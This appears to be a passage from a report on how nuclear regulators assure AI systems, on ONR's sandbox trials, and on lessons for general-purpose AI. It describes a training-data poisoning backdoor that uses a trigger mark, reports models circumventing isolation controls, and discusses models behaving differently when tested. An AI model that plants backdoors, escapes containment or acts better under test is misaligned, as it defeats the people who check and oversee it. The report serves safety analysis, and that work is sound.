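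Moving a model to a new setting can cause similar problems. In the regulators' example, a company has trained an AI camera system to detect fires in an auxiliary building that has no safety role, and wants to use it in a room with safety equipment. The new room may have different lighting, or harmless steam that looks like smoke. A missed fire would also be more serious there, and the developer may not have worked to the standards that safety equipment requires. The company would need to find out what conditions the training data covered and reassess the system for the new room.

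Few companies build an AI system alone. The data, software and hardware may all come from outside, and a developer often starts from a model that another company has trained. Adelard warns that such a model may contain a backdoor, accidental or deliberate, that makes it behave incorrectly in particular circumstances.

An attacker could create a hidden flaw in the model by poisoning its training data. For example, they could add pictures of cracked welds that carry a small mark and label them as sound. The model might then pass every ordinary test but miss any crack with that mark beside it. A failure rate from random tests would be a poor guide to this risk, because the attacker chooses when the failure happens.

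The regulators expect AI systems to give attackers more ways in than conventional software does, and say that showing these AI systems are secure may require new approaches. They refer developers to guidelines on secure AI development that 22 agencies and ministries helped produce. Their paper does not cover the use of AI to break into a nuclear plant's computers.

All this has to go into the documents that support the safety case, in a form that users, developers and regulators can understand. Much of the material is familiar, such as test procedures and user guides. The CNSC, ONR and NRC also want companies to understand how the AI may fail, how a failure could spread, and how uncertain its performance is outside a laboratory. A company needs this information even if it relies on other equipment for safety, because it has to show that this equipment would contain those failures.

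The company must justify its data too. Adelard proposes that it show the data are relevant to the job, trustworthy, and sufficient in quantity and coverage. Adelard also recommends keeping control of every version of the training data, test data, algorithm and finished model, since a change to any of them may invalidate earlier evidence.

### What ONR's consultants concluded

In two reports for ONR dated March 2026, Adelard examines whether this approach can work. The reports are a useful but not fully independent check on the joint paper, because Adelard had advised ONR on AI before and builds on the joint paper's ideas. Adelard based its conclusions on analysis and a review of existing research, without new experiments.

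Adelard found the problems of specifying and testing AI "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications. An AI component therefore cannot yet be as reliable as conventional software. But Adelard does not conclude that plants should avoid AI. A company could argue that the plant can tolerate the AI's failures, that other equipment or people will prevent harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. The joint paper contains versions of all three arguments.

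Participants in an exercise by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reached a similar conclusion. They saw considerable potential in AI for real-time monitoring but found that technical justification was still a challenge, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. They also concluded that explainability alone is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences. An explanation may help an engineer understand a mistake, but it does not limit the damage the mistake causes.

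There is little operating experience to check any of this against. ONR reported in April 2026 that operational use of AI at nuclear installations was still limited, particularly in support of safety-related functions. Adelard's route map therefore proposes that the industry deploy AI in four stages, starting with simpler and less critical systems.

| Stage | Risk | Possible example | What the company would argue |
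|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal | A tool that draws operators' attention to particular alarms | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions |
| Two | Safety-related, but the surrounding system can contain it | An AI shutdown function with a conventional system or an operator as backup | Limits and monitors will deal with failures |
| Three | Safety-related and difficult to contain | A neural network whose decisions a simpler model can veto | The consequences are tolerable, for instance because the system has a safe state to fall back on |
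| Four | Safety-critical | None given | Strict constraints make the risk acceptable in view of the benefits |

The shutdown function in stage two still needs some evidence of reliability, because each false alarm would cause an outage. In stage three, the monitor may also be an AI model, though one that is easier to understand. The company would have to show that the two models would not fail in the same situations, which could be difficult if they were trained on the same data.

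For stage four, Adelard suggests constraints such as forbidding full autonomy without effective human supervision. It expects that companies may have to favour models that people can understand over ones that perform better. It acknowledges that the constraints could become so strict that AI would lose its advantage over conventional equipment.

Adelard wants research on all four stages to proceed at the same time, and sets out a separate timetable with three phases. The first phase would last one or two years and cover work on the immediate gaps. In the second, from years one to five, regulators might accept the first AI components for less demanding safety roles. In the third, three to ten years from the start, critical systems would become justifiable, including some in control rooms. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase.

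## What happened when the principles were tried, and do they carry over to other fields?

Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR and four companies responsible for nuclear sites worked through realistic uses of AI in a regulatory sandbox. ONR received £261,028 for the project from a government fund that helps regulators experiment with AI. One aim was to shift the industry's attention from uses with little autonomy and little effect on safety towards those in the middle of the joint paper's chart.

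The companies were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator also took part. ONR limited the project to models that do a single task, learn from labelled examples and stay fixed once trained, which ruled out language models. ONR noted that it is much easier for a person to check whether a model has found a flaw in a weld image than to check a general-purpose generative model.

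### Welds and waste

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the Hinkley Point C company want AI to examine radiographs of welds for pores and other defects that could let radioactive material leak. One AI component would separate clear images from those with defects, and a second would decide which defects need action. A radiographer would review every image marked for action but look at the cleared ones only periodically.

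The target is to detect 90% of actionable defects with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. A company could support a claim to meet it by testing the system on 29 defective welds without a miss. But a system that only just met the target would miss one in ten actionable defects. If the radiographer sampled 5% of the images the system had cleared, they would see only one in 20 of the missed defects, so the plant would need other ways to prevent or detect a leak.

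The developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so the tests could not measure how often the AI would raise a false alarm about a sound weld. Since most welds are sound, even a modest rate of false alarms could use up much of the time the AI saves.

Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services brought two waste projects. In the first, an AI system estimates how runny sludge is from video of how drops of it deform, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. The provisional target is to get at least two of every three drops right.

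In the second, AI picks out particular items from mixed waste to keep more radioactive items apart from less radioactive ones. Workers currently do this by hand without error, and the companies want to keep that record. So far, the model detects only about 80% of the items.

A conventional gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies, which is the kind of simple, separate safeguard the joint paper recommends. But the detector may not help with items the AI overlooks unless the designers also make it scan what the AI leaves behind.

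The industry is interested because of the possible savings. ONR estimates these at about £20 million for weld inspection at a typical new power station, £100 million to £500 million for the sludge project, and more than £400 million for sorting across the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's sites.

### What the sandbox found

The participants drafted parts of mock assurance cases for these uses. Each case rested on three claims: that the company has defined the system's requirements well enough, that the system meets them at first, and that it will keep meeting them. The participants then asked what evidence each claim needed and whether a company could get it.

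Defining the requirements means deciding how to balance missed defects against false alarms. A more sensitive weld-inspection system misses fewer defects but creates more work for radiographers. ONR warned that if the requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear point of reference, because nobody can say exactly what counts as a failure.

The second claim ran into a problem with training data, because good manufacturing produces so few defective welds that developers may not have enough real examples. They can use artificial images or data from other industries, but then they have to show that these resemble the defects in the plant.

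The third claim depends on how a company handles changes. ONR said not every change requires complete revalidation, and it wants companies to have a method for deciding which ones do. Adelard took a stricter view of changes to the training process. A company that plans to retrain its model each year would need to know which view an inspector will take.

ONR also warned that intellectual property issues may arise when a licensee asks a supplier for evidence about a model or its training data. The sandbox did not test this, since the weld and sludge systems are in-house projects. A licensee stays legally accountable whether it builds a system or buys one, so it needs staff who can judge what it is buying. ONR said the nuclear sector currently has few people with those skills.

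ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. This finding is fairly weak because it is based on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. In some of the uses, other steps in the work would catch many of the AI's mistakes, so little depended on the AI. The short timetable also limited how much suppliers and outside experts could take part.

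ONR was also judging its own framework, in a project whose stated purpose was to accelerate the use of AI. It concluded that goal-setting regulation accommodates AI better than a rules-based regime can, but no rules-based regulator worked through the same uses for comparison. ONR plans to review the project with its partners in early 2027, and progress towards a real safety case by then would be much better evidence.

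### The international exercise

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a similar programme called RegLab. Its first exercise brought about 30 regulators, licensees, vendors and technologists from seven countries to Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They discussed a hypothetical AI system that monitors data from many sensors in real time and flags unusual behaviour. A plant might use it to catch faults early, track changing risks, schedule maintenance, or justify running closer to its operating limits.

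Running the plant closer to its limits is the most difficult of these uses, because the plant would have less margin if the AI were wrong. The participants insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for this use. ANS reported that they also suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models, and setting tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

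The published report followed in April 2026. The participants wanted AI systems to give justifications that people can quantify and audit, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They did not think explanations were enough for high-consequence uses. For example, a monitoring system might list the sensors behind an alert so that an engineer can check them, but if it misses a fault and raises no alert, there is nothing to explain.

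These conclusions agree closely with the joint paper, but they do not independently confirm it, because the CNSC, ONR and NRC all supported the project and nobody tested a working system.

The second exercise considered more autonomous AI. About 40 participants from eight countries met in Jeju, South Korea, in May 2026 to discuss agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) promised a public report on the findings.

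### What nuclear regulators borrowed

Nuclear regulators have taken several of their methods from other fields. The sandbox participants studied AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for building a safety argument about a machine-learning component. ONR describes it as an established framework developed for the automotive sector. Sandboxes were already in use in finance, aviation and medicine.

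The CNSC, ONR and NRC borrowed less in the joint paper. They refer readers to the international guidelines on secure AI development, the medical-device regulators' ten principles for machine learning, and a guide to deploying AI securely from the US National Security Agency and its partners, but they say that listing a document does not mean they endorse it.

These borrowed ideas cover how to collect evidence and organise an argument. Each field, including nuclear regulation, still has to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

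### What other fields could take

The joint paper does not propose rules for other sectors, so any lessons for them are inferences from how the nuclear practices work. Each practice depends on a condition that another field may not meet. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Nuclear practice | What it depends on | Where the condition might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Closer scrutiny where failure would be more serious | A known use | Software that reads one type of medical scan |
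| External limits on the AI | A range of outputs that engineers know to be safe | A drug pump with a maximum dose |
| Independent backup | A safe state that the backup can reach | A train that can stop |
| One accountable operator | A licence that a regulator can refuse | An airline |
| Safety cases | Claims that someone can test | Automatic emergency braking in cars |

General-purpose AI meets these conditions much less well. The same model may write a poem, answer a medical question and operate a computer, so its developer cannot place it in one region of the joint paper's chart. The organisation that deploys the model can often classify its own use, so a health or transport regulator could still scrutinise uses more closely when their consequences could be more serious. This approach would not cover misuse by customers, or harm during training, before the model has any approved use.

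Grading also requires knowing clearly which failure to prevent. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the EU's AI Act on this point in an interview with Christiane Weihe. Khlaaf said the Act's definition of "systemic risk" combines a system's safety with wider social and economic risks, although the two need very different remedies.

External limits are as hard to set for text and code as for written advice on repairing a pump. A company can more easily limit what a model can do, for example by blocking its access to the internet or to payment systems. But unlike a pump controller, an AI agent may look for ways around a barrier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models circumvented controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. A nuclear plant's layers of protection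 have to be independent, and a barrier that the AI can defeat is not independent of it.

A backup needs a safe state to put the system in, and for a general-purpose model the obvious one is switched off. OpenAI can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). This prevents further actions but does not reverse earlier ones, such as sending data to an outside computer. Switching a model off may also do harm once hospitals or businesses depend on it. If thousands of organisations use the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once. Nuclear regulators worry about this kind of common-cause failure too, but on a much smaller scale.

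Responsibility is also more divided. A nuclear site has one licensee, but a general-purpose model may have a developer, a company that hosts it, another that builds it into a product, and millions of users. OpenAI's proposal to governments would require each of these groups to secure the systems it controls. A regulator could instead hold the deploying organisation accountable for everything, as ONR does with licensees. That organisation would then need evidence from the developer, but a small clinic, for example, has far less power to demand it than a nuclear company does.

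Safety cases are the most flexible of the five practices, because a company can write one about almost anything, but testable claims are hard to find. A company can test whether a model finds 90% of a certain kind of weld defect. Nobody can list every conversation and task a general-purpose model will face, so a company cannot test in the same way whether the model will behave acceptably in all of them. A safety case that tried to show this would already fail at the sandbox's first claim, that the requirements are sufficiently defined. Narrower claims might succeed, such as that a model in training cannot reach the internet or that staff can stop it in time.

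### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI is trying to write safety cases for some of these narrower claims. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing such training on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

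The guidelines cover how OpenAI trains, contains and monitors the model. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes the process. After the training team writes its case, a colleague looks for weaknesses in it and writes an objection, and the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must begin a plan to pause every affected run.

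In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to a model's whole life. OpenAI uses the term "defense in depth" for safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

Nuclear engineers would recognise most of this. But safety cases and defence in depth are far older than the joint paper, so the resemblance does not suggest that OpenAI took the ideas from it.

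The two systems differ most in who can refuse permission. OpenAI gives the veto to its own executives, whereas ONR can withhold permission from a company that wants to go ahead. OpenAI plans to give auditors enough access to check its safety cases. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also reports that on-site assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun, under protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outside assessors can expose a weak argument, but that does not give them the power to stop the training.

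The evidence is also harder to interpret than in a nuclear plant, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models do this. A weld-inspection model may do badly on unfamiliar images, but it does not behave better because someone is testing it. If a model might do so, a long run of good test results is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

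### The case for and against

Several writers think AI companies should adopt more of these practices anyway. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers start producing and sharing safety cases now and commit to using them in deployment decisions. It also suggests that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* argues that AI can learn from risk management in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals instead of starting from scratch. A former safety lead at OpenAI went further, calling for AI to be regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

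The best argument on this side is that waiting for perfect methods would leave companies with no discipline. A developer has to state its assumptions even in an incomplete safety case, and others can then challenge them.

The main argument against carrying this approach over to other fields is that a safety case could make a system look safer than it is. The nuclear industry gives some grounds for this worry, because Adelard's hopes for AI in nuclear plants rest largely on the equipment and people around the AI, and a general-purpose model often has no conventional system behind it. A regulator who applied nuclear standards strictly might have to forbid some uses, but a company that adopted only the documents, without the strict standards, would avoid such a ban.

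Khlaaf does not fully agree with either side. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, Khlaaf (2023) objected that comparisons with nuclear dangers relied on a hypothetical and unproven risk of human-level AI soon emerging from models such as ChatGPT. That objection is weaker now that models are far more capable. But the case for nuclear-style engineering does not depend on predicting extinction. The ordinary harm caused by the mistakes of a model that helps run a hospital could justify strict assurance.

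Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) also argue, in *Fission for Algorithms*, that the AI industry's demand for electricity is undermining nuclear regulation, as companies look to reactors for an additional five to fifty gigawatts by 2028. They warn against using generative AI to prepare licensing documents. Khlaaf told Weihe that people who see nuclear regulatory processes as mere paperwork do not understand nuclear safety. An AI company could make the same mistake with its own safety cases by treating the document as the goal and neglecting the engineering it is supposed to describe.
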